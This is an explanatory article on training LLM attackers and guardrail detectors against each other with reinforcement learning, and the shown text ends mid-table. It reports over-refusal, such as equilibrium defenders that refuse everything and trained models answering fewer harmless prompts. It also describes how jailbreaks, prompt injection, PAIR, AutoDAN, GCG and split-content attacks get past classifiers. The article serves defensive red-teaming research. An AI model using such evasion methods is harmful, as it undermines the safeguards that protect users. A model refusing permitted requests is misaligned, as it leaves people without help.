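# Training attackers and detectors against each other with reinforcement learning

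## Detectors, attackers and reinforcement learning

A detector is a program that reads an input, gives it a score, and flags it if the score is high enough. Banks run detectors on payments, antivirus companies on files, and AI companies on the messages people send to chatbots. One way to test and improve a detector is to train a model, called the attacker, to get past it. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries things and receives a number for how well each one worked.

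A company might put a filter in front of its chatbot to block messages that look like requests for something harmful. To find requests that the filter misses, the company can have a language model write harmful requests in many different wordings. The model receives a reward of 1 for each request that gets through and 0 for each one the filter blocks. Training makes the rewarded wordings more likely, so later batches get through more often. The company can then retrain the filter on the requests it missed and repeat the process.

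Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, study a very similar loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where the attacker targets the safeguards of language models for financial services. They point out that some attacks are wrongly counted as successes. An attack can leave out the personal data it was supposed to carry, or the reward program can credit a reply that never broke the policy under test. The result therefore also depends on the judge, which decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the attacker learns to score well on whatever the judge measures.

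### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so either rate alone means little. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, found that the commercial product Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions). It also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts written in the same style.

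The usual way to set a detector's threshold is to run it on harmless inputs and pick the score that only a tolerable share of them, say 5%, exceed. This works as long as those inputs resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal states. They set its threshold for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then ran it on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on which of four language models it was reading.

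Even a false positive rate that holds up can be far too high, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 attacks arrive among a million harmless messages, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. About 0.9% of its alarms are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the two rates, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

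$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would raise the precision in the example only from 0.9% to 1%. Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector catches all 20 of those records, the false positive rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 before two thirds of the alarms are real.

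The same problem occurs with detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. This measure does not depend on how rare attacks are. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) had an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

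Low false-alarm rates are possible in at least some settings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a filter that refuses 0.05% of harmless queries in real traffic. If that rate replaces the 1% above and detection stays at the assumed 90%, false alarms fall from 10,000 to 500, and about 15% of alarms are right. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the low rate comes partly from using two stages. A detector that needs little computing screens everything and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate one, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal.

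An attacker produces only attacks, so running one against a detector measures the detection rate but not the false positive rate. A filter that blocked every message would catch every attack. A higher detection rate after retraining is therefore hard to interpret until someone measures the false positive rate again.

### How reinforcement learning trains an attacker

The model's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. An action is something the model does, here the message it writes. The reward is a number that scores the action. The update is a small change to the model's internal weights that makes well-rewarded actions more probable and badly rewarded ones less. The model then writes a new batch of messages, and the cycle repeats.

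The attacker's developers can do all of this by sending messages and seeing what happens, without looking inside the detector. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed their method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* for this situation. They did not assume that they could compute how a small change to the input would alter the output of either the chatbot under attack or the classifier that judged its replies.

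A raw reward is a poor guide for the update, though. If the attacker already succeeds nine times in ten, another success is hardly news, whereas a success at one in a hundred is worth a lot. What the update needs is the advantage: how much better an action did than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

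$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker writes four versions of one harmful request and only the first gets past the filter. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$. The first message's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and the advantage of each of the others is −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the first message and lowers that of the other three. In the basic version, every token of a message receives the same advantage, so it takes many groups to identify which part of the first message got it past the filter.

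If all four get through, or none do, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero and the formula breaks down. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), sets the advantage to zero in that case, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. An attacker that always or never beats the detector therefore stops learning. Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain at least one success and one failure. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes rare successes count for more. A single success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of about 3.9, compared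 with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds.

Most recipes add a KL penalty, which lowers the objective in proportion to how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it was before training. Perez and colleagues used one to stop their attacker from collapsing onto a single successful message. At the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew an offensive reply from the chatbot more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Some newer work omits the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models for mathematics, does so to encourage exploration.

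GRPO is common in recent attacker training but not universal. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several earlier studies that used it and two systems that trained both sides without it. Of these two, Self-RedTeam used a method related to PPO, and AdvGame used one that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, after its developers found GRPO unstable.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, red teaming and guardrails

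*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on AI, defines a jailbreak as a user's attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output. The filter in front of the chatbot is meant to catch jailbreaks.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine a developer's trusted instructions with less trusted text in a single input. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be the victim.

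Red teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by attacking it. People did most of it at first. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's early testing as mainly manual, with outside experts trying out an image generator in 2022. Training a model to attack the system automates part of this work.

A guardrail classifier is a detector that blocks harmful requests to a language model or harmful replies from it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target these detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

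In much of the research, the defender is a language model that answers questions or acts as an agent, rather than a detector. Such a model fails through what it writes or does, while a detector fails by giving an attack too low a score. Perez and colleagues, for instance, attacked a chatbot and used a classifier only as the judge. Results from one kind of defender may carry over to the other, but this needs to be checked.

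The attack success rate, the standard measure of an attacker, also needs care because studies calculate it differently. Some count the share of attempts that succeed, and others the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. An attacker that succeeds in one of 100 attempts in every scenario scores 1% by the first method and 100% by the second.

### Three ways to arrange the training

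The simplest arrangement freezes the detector and trains only the attacker. Because the detector doesn't change, a rising success rate means that the attacker has found a weakness. This tests the detector without strengthening it, but the successful attacks are useful afterwards. *CHASE* (2026) uses GRPO to train an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that answers prompts rather than a detector, and then uses the successful attacks to harden that same model.

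Developers can also do the reverse and train the detector on a fixed set of attacks, written by people or generated with existing techniques. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Further testing found two families of attack that still worked: splitting harmful content into innocent-looking pieces, and having the model disguise its answer. Unlike a fixed set of attacks, attackers can respond to what the detector has learned. Anthropic names automated red teaming as one possible source of better training data.

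In co-training, developers update the attacker and defender in turn or together, each against the other's latest behaviour. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one such round, in which the defender is a language model. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, the defender replies, a classifier judges the replies, and the attacker takes one pass of a group-relative update. The whole sequence then repeats with the updated attacker. After that, the defender trains if there are at least four successful attacks to learn from.

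Co-training can also involve a detector. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard to flag an agent's proposed tool calls when they would violate a policy. The attacker draws on an archive of strategies that grows each round. During training, the system executes valid calls in a sandbox even when the guard would have blocked them, to find out whether the guard was right. The guard then trains on equal numbers of compliant and violating calls.

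Training against an opponent that is also learning creates additional problems. If the defender gets too far ahead, every attempt in the attacker's groups scores zero and the attacker stops learning, so Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker alone before co-training began. A defender rewarded only for resisting can learn to refuse everything, so they also included harmless requests and rewarded helpful answers to them. Co-training may or may not settle into an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

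Training the defender alongside the attacker does not necessarily keep the attacks varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared a frozen defender with a co-trained one and found that the attacker's output lost its variety in both cases. Updating the defender delayed the loss by about six iterations.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2014, and later researchers produced stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed limit signs. Also in 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data, a second learns to distinguish it from real data, and each improves against the other. Co-training an attacker and a detector is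 similar, but the generator in the original design learns from gradients that pass back through its opponent, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs only a reward.

This work extended to language models in 2022, when Perez and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters while a classifier checked the replies for offensive content. Before reinforcement learning, half a million of the attacker's questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%. Later that year, Anthropic released 38,961 red-team attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a fixed collection that a defender can train on. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success, to address the repetitive attacks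 that Perez and colleagues had encountered.

By July 2026, co-training had reached the scale of commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is an attacker trained alongside a varied collection of defenders, using as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders, which were language models that act rather than detectors, earned reward for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, and it keeps the attacker in-house.

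## The game between attacker and defender, and what its equilibrium guarantees

When an attacker and a defender train against each other, the attack success rate depends on both. It can fall because the defender has improved or because the attacker has got stuck. Researchers can use game theory to analyze how one side would do against the best possible opponent, and several groups have used it to argue that co-training leads towards a safe model.

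### Two detectors and two attacks

Suppose a company can run either of two detectors, D1 and D2, and an attacker knows two kinds of attack, A1 and A2. The table gives the share of each kind of attack that evades each detector.

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector D1 | 10% | 60% |
| Detector D2 | 50% | 20% |

The attacker wants this number high and the defender wants it low. If neither cares about anything else, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel. Most real detection games are general-sum, because a false alarm hurts the defender but usually doesn't help the attacker.

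A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. D1 is the best response to A1, since it lets through 10% while D2 lets through 50%. But the best response to D1 is A2, the best response to A2 is D2, and the best response to D2 is A1, to which the best response is again D1. Many co-training recipes train the two sides in turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, freeze one model while the other trains and swap after a fixed number of steps. In the two-by-two game, sides that fully retrain on each turn would cycle forever, yet the defender would appear to make progress on each of its turns. Switching to D2 cuts evasion from 60% to 20%, and switching back to D1 later cuts it from 50% to 10%.

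The defender can leave the circle by choosing a detector at random for each message. If it uses D1 with probability $p$, attack A1 evades with probability $0.1p + 0.5(1-p)$ and A2 with probability $0.6p + 0.2(1-p)$. The attacker will pick whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

$$0.5 - 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.4p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.375$$

With D1 reading 37.5% of messages, each attack evades 35% of the time. The same calculation for the attacker gives an even split between A1 and A2, and then 35% of attacks get through whichever detector the defender picks. Neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, which is what makes this a Nash equilibrium, and 35% is the value of the game. (The mixture only works if the attacker can't tell which detector will read a given message.)

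A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the opponent's best response than the value of the game. Always using D1 has an exploitability of 60 − 35 = 25 points, always using D2 has 15, and the mixture has zero. Suppose the company trains its defender only against A1. The defender picks D1, and the company measures an evasion rate of 10%. That rate is correct for A1, but D1 lets through 60% of A2.

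With only two attacks, the table shows the best response. Nobody can list every message that people might send to a chatbot, so researchers estimate exploitability by training a new attacker against the frozen defender or by running known attacks on it. Either method can show that a defender is exploitable, but failed attacks don't rule it out, because a better attack may exist. Some training methods, such as double oracle, deal with the circling by adding each new best response to a pool of opponents.

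### The safety theorem of Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equilibrium argument to motivate its training method, Self-RedTeam. One language model plays both roles. It rewrites a request when given the attacker's instructions and replies when given the defender's. The defender therefore answers requests rather than acting as a detector.

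In the idealised version of the game, a reward model gives each prompt $y_A$ and reply $y_D$ a score $r$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a plain refusal scores 0. Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the average score when the attacker follows strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender follows strategy $\pi_D$. The attacker tries to lower this average and the defender tries to raise it:

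$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$$

According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score at −1. An attacker at equilibrium can't improve by switching strategies, so the score must already be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

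This argument treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its replies. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only in expectation. For example, if a safe and helpful answer to a prompt scores 1, a defender could reply unsafely half the time and still average 0. The original guarantee still holds for requests where no safe reply scores above 0, because any chance of an unsafe reply pulls the average below 0.

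Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If such a defender had any chance of giving an unsafe reply, it could score higher by refusing instead, so all its possible replies must be safe. They say that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, and their training only approximates it.

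In a talk titled *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques, a senior author of Self-RedTeam, presented the theorem as a step towards a provably safe model. Jaques said that at equilibrium the defender can respond safely to "any prompt X that the adversary can pose". This is true of a trained model only if the reward model is right, training reaches the equilibrium, and the attacker can pose any prompt.

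### Whether the premises hold

"Safe" in the theorem means that the reward model gives a score of at least 0. In Self-RedTeam's main experiments, that model was WildGuard, a classifier with seven billion parameters. If WildGuard labels a harmful reply as harmless, a defender at equilibrium can still give that reply. The attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, so training does not discourage it.

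Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on using WildGuard as the judge. Training with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, gave better results than training with WildGuard on eight of eleven safety measures. Attack success also fell in tests scored by other judges, including GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the model learned more than WildGuard's quirks, but the theorem assumes much more, that the judge is right about every reply an attacker could elicit.

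Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium, whereas the developers of DuoGuard, a guardrail classifier, argue that their training converges. Self-RedTeam's runs stopped after 200 steps. As evidence that they came close to the equilibrium, the paper reports that the share of harmless replies to the model's own attacks settled near 100%. But this figure measures one defender against one attacker, like the 10% that D1 scored against A1.

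Other attackers sometimes succeeded against the trained Qwen models. PAIR, in which a language model refines a prompt over several tries, succeeded 10.8% to 18.5% of the time, and AutoDAN, which searches for a prompt by optimisation, succeeded 10.5% to 45.2% of the time. The theorem covers both methods because each ends in a single prompt, so both rates would be zero at equilibrium with a perfect judge. A different judge scored these tests, so some of the successes may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

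Stable training also doesn't establish an equilibrium on its own. In the two-by-two game, the defender would stay at D1 if the attacker never discovered A2. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, and interpreted the levelling-off in results as an approach to equilibrium. An automated attack called AutoDAN-Turbo nevertheless succeeded on 54.7% of harmful requests against their defender. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-Red's self-play as stable, and found it a more scalable way to improve robustness than attacks from frozen models. That finding is a practical argument for co-training, but it doesn't show that training reached an equilibrium.

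The rewards used in practice also differ from those in the theorem. Self-RedTeam adds rewards for following a format and for keeping the original intent of a request. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as penalties for breaking rules, and argue that the resulting error stays bounded if the penalties are large enough. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks spread over a sequence of messages, gives a bound for its own rewards: if neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating in the game as scored, neither can gain more than $\varepsilon + 0.50$ in the zero-sum version. So even at an exact equilibrium of the scored game, one side could still gain up to 0.50 by deviating in the zero-sum version.

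The premise that the attacker can use any prompt fails more clearly. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites requests from a dataset, loses reward if the rewrite turns a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse, and pays a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. A language model gives every text some probability, but reinforcement learning only reinforces texts that the model actually writes. Each round also consists of one prompt and one reply, so the game doesn't cover longer conversations. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, succeeded on 76% to 88% of harmful behaviours before Self-RedTeam training and on 62% to 80% afterwards.

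The proof also relies on the defender being able to refuse any prompt without losing points, whereas the rewards Self-RedTeam actually uses penalise refusing harmless requests. To reconcile the two, Liu and colleagues exclude defenders that refuse harmless requests from the allowed strategies, and maintain that the theorem still applies. But this also excludes the always-refusing defender that the proof depends on. One could repair the proof by assuming that some allowed defender refuses all harmful requests and safely answers all harmless ones, though that comes close to assuming the existence of the model that training is supposed to produce.

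### What Self-RedTeam achieved in experiments

The theorem only weakly supports the method, but the experimental results don't depend on it. Liu and colleagues trained five models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. They used 26,000 requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrote half of the requests, and the rest went directly to the defender. The table shows percentages before and after training. The first two columns show how often disguised harmful prompts from two benchmarks drew a harmful reply, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless prompts worded to look like attacks.

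| Model | WildGuardTest, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 → 24.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3 → 17.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9 → 8.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 → 9.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 47.8 → 13.8 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 |

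These improvements are substantial, but the models are still far from replying safely to any prompt. In the talk, Jaques said the method makes models up to 95% safer. That figure matches one of the best individual results, on plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The four models that already had safety training showed an average relative improvement of 33% to 45% across the harmful-request benchmarks.

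Some of this gain seems to come from having an opponent that learns. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on fixed prompts, 50.5% of the disguised WildJailbreak attacks worked, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The two methods were about equal on another benchmark, DAN. Both versions also trained on examples of ordinary, helpful conversation. Self-play without those examples reduced the share of WildJailbreak attacks that worked to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in AlpacaEval 2, a comparison of general answer quality, dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the examples, the win rate rose slightly, to 38.1%.

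### A defender that refuses everything

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) accepts that an equilibrium defender is safe but objects that it may also be useless. If the defender refuses every prompt, every prompt scores 0, so the attacker can't do better by choosing different ones. And if the attacker only sends requests for which no reply is worth more than a refusal, the defender gains nothing by answering. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

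The other extreme is a defender they call an oracle, which replies safely to malicious requests and gives the most helpful safe answer to everything else. An attacker facing the oracle would also send only malicious requests, because any other prompt would give the defender points. Both equilibria therefore have a score of 0. The attacker never asks a harmless question in either equilibrium, so the game doesn't show whether the defender would answer one.

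The defender also has a trivial option, which is to flag every message. In the two-by-two game, a third detector that did so would be the defender's best choice against any attacker strategy, unless the game also penalized false alarms.

In practice, Self-RedTeam does reduce the defender's reward for refusing harmless requests, which make up half of its starting requests, and the trained models still answer most harmless prompts. The objection therefore applies more to the theorem than to the models. If the models remain helpful, it is because of the choice of data and the refusal penalty, since reaching equilibrium would not ensure helpfulness. Training can still push a model towards refusal, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that the model writes before each reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless prompts.

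### One set of weights in both roles

La Malfa and colleagues also object to the use of one model for both roles. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in which to change them to make the text $y$ more likely. Adding up the updates for the two roles gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

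If the defender resists an attack and earns a positive score, the update makes its reply more likely and the attack less likely. If a jailbreak succeeds, the score is negative and both effects reverse. Two separate models would receive the same signals, but here they cause a problem because both change the same weights.

Let $g_D$ and $g_A$ be the defender's and attacker's parts of the update. A small step of size $\eta$ that trains only the defender also changes the model's skill at writing attacks, by roughly $\eta\, g_A \cdot g_D$. If this product is negative, learning to resist attacks makes the model worse at writing them, so the defender then faces weaker attacks. La Malfa and colleagues argue that training drifts into what they call self-consistency, where the model avoids prompts it can already handle without discovering stronger ones, and pressure on the defender fades. The algebra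 shows that the roles interfere with each other, but it doesn't determine the sign or size of the effect in a real model, so the claim that pressure fades needs experimental support.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that this interference can be total under GRPO, which compares each reward with the average of its group. If a zero-sum game scores the same output once in each role and puts both scores in one group, every reward $r$ has a matching $-r$, and the updates cancel exactly. Self-RedTeam avoids this because its attacker and defender write different texts. It also normalises each role's advantages separately, which Liu and colleagues found critical for letting one model learn from opposite rewards.

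*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another method with shared weights, but it does not treat the coupling as a defect and credits the method's zero-sum rewards with stabilising training.

### Separate adapters and separate models

To remove the interference, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original model and train two adapters, one for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, here about 1% to 3% of the model's size. Training the defender then does not change the attacker's weights. They call the method Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, keep Self-RedTeam's objective, and test it on the same three sizes of Qwen2.5.

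The adapters helped the smallest model most. Disguised attacks from WildGuardTest succeeded against the 3B model 28.2% of the time before training, 23.4% after Self-RedTeam and 12.2% with adapters. At 7B the two methods were close, at 17.8% for Self-RedTeam and 16.9% with adapters. At 14B Self-RedTeam was slightly ahead, at 11.6% against 13.1%, and it also did better on the disguised attacks from WildJailbreak and HarmBench. If sharing weights severely weakens the attacker, any resulting harm to the defender is hard to see at 14B.

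The researchers then tested each method's attacker against the other method's defender, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Attackers with adapters succeeded on 17% of requests at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded on 6% at both sizes. Chance would not easily explain this gap of 11 to 12 points, even with only 100 requests. The gap could come from stronger attackers, stronger defenders or both, because each pairing changes both sides.

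Against the untrained base model, which allows a comparison of the attackers alone, the adapter attackers succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam. This supports the idea that separate roles produce stronger attackers, though the two methods also differ in how many weights they train. The adapter attackers also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens against 59 at 3B, and La Malfa and colleagues attribute much of the success to length and varied wording. Some adapter runs degenerated into nonsense output, such as endless exclamation marks.

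MAGIC (Wen et al.) uses separate full models for the attacker and defender. The attacker first learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and then the two models train in turn. Training reduced the success rate of disguised WildGuardTest attacks against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%, compared with 25.5% for Self-RedTeam, but the classifier that scored this test had also supplied MAGIC's rewards. MAGIC's lead was smaller on HarmBench with GPT-4o as the judge, where PAIR attacks succeeded on 25.3% of requests against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam.

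In one of MAGIC's comparisons, disguised harmful prompts succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained without an attacker, and 19.8% of the time against MAGIC's defender. But the defender trained without an attacker answered only 49.6% of disguised harmless prompts, while MAGIC's answered 96.8%. The attacker's rewrites seem to have been most useful for teaching the defender to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

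### AdvGame and general-sum training

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and drop the zero-sum assumption. Their method, AdvGame, also trains the attacker and defender as separate models, because they consider a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted unsafe as a defender. They argue that zero-sum rewards let the attacker win without finding any real weakness. It only has to make the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of handling a harmful request.

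AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A deflection is a reply that avoids the request and offers safe, related information. The defender's objective is to deflect harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, and gibberish meets neither side's objective.

The rewards come from a judge that compares pairs. For the defender, the judge picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. For the attacker, it compares two rewritten prompts together with the replies they drew, and a rewrite that changes the original meaning loses to one that keeps it. Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons because language models compare two texts more reliably than they score one.

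The game in AdvGame has a single equilibrium, at least in an idealised version where each model can set the probability of every text freely. This is because the KL penalties give each side exactly one optimal strategy, so a defender that refuses everything and an oracle cannot both be solutions. But the penalties also rule out a guarantee of perfect safety, because an unsafe reply never becomes impossible if the original model could have written it. The best strategy under a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With AdvGame's $\beta$ of 0.1, if an unsafe reply scores one point below a safe one, its probability relative to the safe one falls by a factor of about 22,000.

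The experiments compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o judging harmfulness. All figures in the table are percentages. The first three rows give the share of harmful prompts that worked, so lower is better. The last two rows cover general usefulness and harmless prompts that look like attacks, and higher is better for both.

| | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
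|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

On Qwen, AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam but refuses modestly more often. The Llama model became more useful by the Arena-Hard measure and safer on most tests, but it stopped answering about 30% of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Paulus and colleagues also had to train the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves. Their copy answered 72.8% of harmless prompts, compared with the 93.6% originally reported for Self-RedTeam, though the two figures come from different judges.

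The paper's other experiments suggest that most of this improvement came from something other than the general-sum game. The variant closest to Self-RedTeam kept the separate models and the new attacker reward but used GRPO with ordinary scores. On Qwen, its HarmBench rate was 14.9%, barely below Self-RedTeam's 16.8%, although it did clearly better on WildJailbreak, with 22.3% against 41.1%. Replacing the pairwise judge in the full method with one that scores each reply separately raised the HarmBench rate from 4.7% to 14.1%. Generating the training texts with the latest weights instead of a running average of recent ones raised it to 19.9%. Freezing the attacker had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak.

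AdvGame's defender also held up well against attacks designed for it, as long as they resembled prompts its own attacker could write. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 7.2% of HarmBench requests against AdvGame's Qwen model and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's. GCG uses the model's weights to build strings that are usually unreadable, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of their training. It succeeded on 25.3% of requests against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Both rates are far below the original model's 61.6%, but AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam disappears with GCG.

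## Reward functions and what each setting changes

In AdvGame's HarmBench results, how the judge awarded rewards mattered more than whether the attacker kept learning. Most reward functions are weighted sums of a few terms. Developers choose the weights, and simple arithmetic often shows what changing one would do.

An attacker's reward is usually based on the harm or disruption the attack causes. Developers may subtract penalties for being caught by the detector, for the resources the attack uses, or for how much it alters the input. They may also add small bonuses for a valid format and for novelty. A detector gains reward for catching attacks and loses it for misses and false alarms. Some designs drop most of these terms. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the attacker earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, which may contribute to the loss of variety in its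 output.

### The detection penalty and the choice of attack

Suppose an attacker can choose among three attacks, and its average reward is

$$\text{reward} = \text{effect} - w \times \text{chance of detection}$$

The weight $w$ sets how much detection hurts. The last three columns give the reward at three values of $w$.

| Attack | Effect | Chance of detection | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ | $w=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
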